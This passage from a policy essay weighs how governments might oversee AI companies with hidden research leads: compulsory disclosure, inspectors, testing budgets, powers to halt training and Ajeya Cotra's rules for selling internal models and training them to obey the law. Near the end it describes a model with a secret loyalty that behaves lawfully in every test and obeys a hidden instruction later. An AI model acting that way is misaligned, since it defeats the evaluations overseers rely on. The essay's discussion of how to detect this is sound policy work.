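The main flaw in METR's assessment is that the company under review decided what others could read. Required disclosure would fix that. IFP wants Congress to require companies to reveal how they manage the risks of automated research, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Barnett would add reports on capabilities and chip stockpiles, and perhaps permanent inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at nuclear plants. McCandlish's objection to publishing a roadmap is weaker against a confidential report to officials with security clearances, but it still applies, because a government office holding every leading laboratory's secrets would attract foreign spies.

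Officials also need people who can understand the reports. IFP proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, which would match the funding of Britain's institute. But a bigger budget would not give the center the right to see internal models, and more testers could not have detected Anthropic's acceleration from its public products. Funding and compulsory access would each be much more useful with the other.

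The wider case for creating powers before anyone needs them, sometimes called radical optionality, rests on how long institutions take to build. Suppose an inspectorate takes two years to set up, and clear evidence of a runaway lead appears six months before the lead becomes irreversible. A government that waits for the evidence will be eighteen months late, even if its leaders agree to act immediately. Starting now may waste some money if the danger never appears.

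Governments can misuse a power that they create as a precaution, which is a bigger worry than wasted money. The Pentagon's use of the 2018 supply-chain law against Anthropic shows how broadly a government can apply such a power. One of IFP's tests for any new measure is whether it avoids creating an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

This risk is a reason to treat the power to obtain information differently from the power to halt training. An official who learns Anthropic's true rate of progress can leak it or misread it, but cannot use it to shut the company down. A power to halt training could do enormous damage if misused, so a law that created one would need a defined trigger, an expiry date and quick access to a judge. IFP suggests setting thresholds for particular kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and computers into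 safety work or into spreading existing models more widely. No one yet knows where to set the thresholds, which is the hardest part.

### Cotra's two rules

Ajeya Cotra has proposed that companies offer for sale every model they use internally. This would address hidden leads more directly than disclosure, because rivals and auditors could try the models themselves. But if OpenAI and Anthropic had been required to immediately sell the models that discovered the cryptographic weaknesses, criminals could have bought them and looked for the same weaknesses before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. A safer version would start with government testers and approved customers and widen access later, but it would also preserve part of the lead for longer.

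A company can also do more with its model than its customers can, because it has more computing power to run it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's rough claim that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. If a company has a million copies of a model doing research and its nearest customer can afford a hundred, access to the same model doesn't give them equal power. Cotra's rule would most help rivals that already own large data centres. The company could also evade the rule by charging a price that nobody would pay, so a regulator would have to supervise the terms of sale.

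Her other rule, that companies train models to obey the law rather than the company, addresses a different danger. It would make a coup harder, because an AI system running police drones would refuse an executive's illegal order. The rule would not stop a company from gaining enormous influence legally. It also would not help where the law is out of date, since a model that obeyed every legal order might have helped with the surveillance that Anthropic refused.

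In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls for two outside checks, one on sales of internal models and one for secret loyalty. The first would mostly require records and inspections. The second is harder, because a model might behave lawfully in every test and obey a hidden instruction later. Inspectors would probably need to see the training data and a log of everyone who had altered the model. METR's experience suggests that companies will not voluntarily hand over such material and let others publish it.

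### Can the companies restrain themselves?

The companies have behaved better than a cynic would expect. They took their cryptography findings to the government, and Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive data and promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in improving its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Given this evidence, a government might reasonably spend a year designing a careful law instead of rushing out a bad one. Companies can also change voluntary measures within days when the technology changes.

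But Amodei made his appeal in the same weeks that METR was finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. He may have been sincere. A company that slows down alone loses its place to a competitor, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, whose value would depend partly on staying ahead. Only a rule that binds every company removes these disadvantages of slowing down.

Voluntary restraint is also least reliable when a company's power most needs limiting. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to report weaknesses in cryptography, because their own systems rely on it. But an executive who planned to use a secret lead against the state would have strong reasons to hide it, and would not invite an outside evaluator such as METR.
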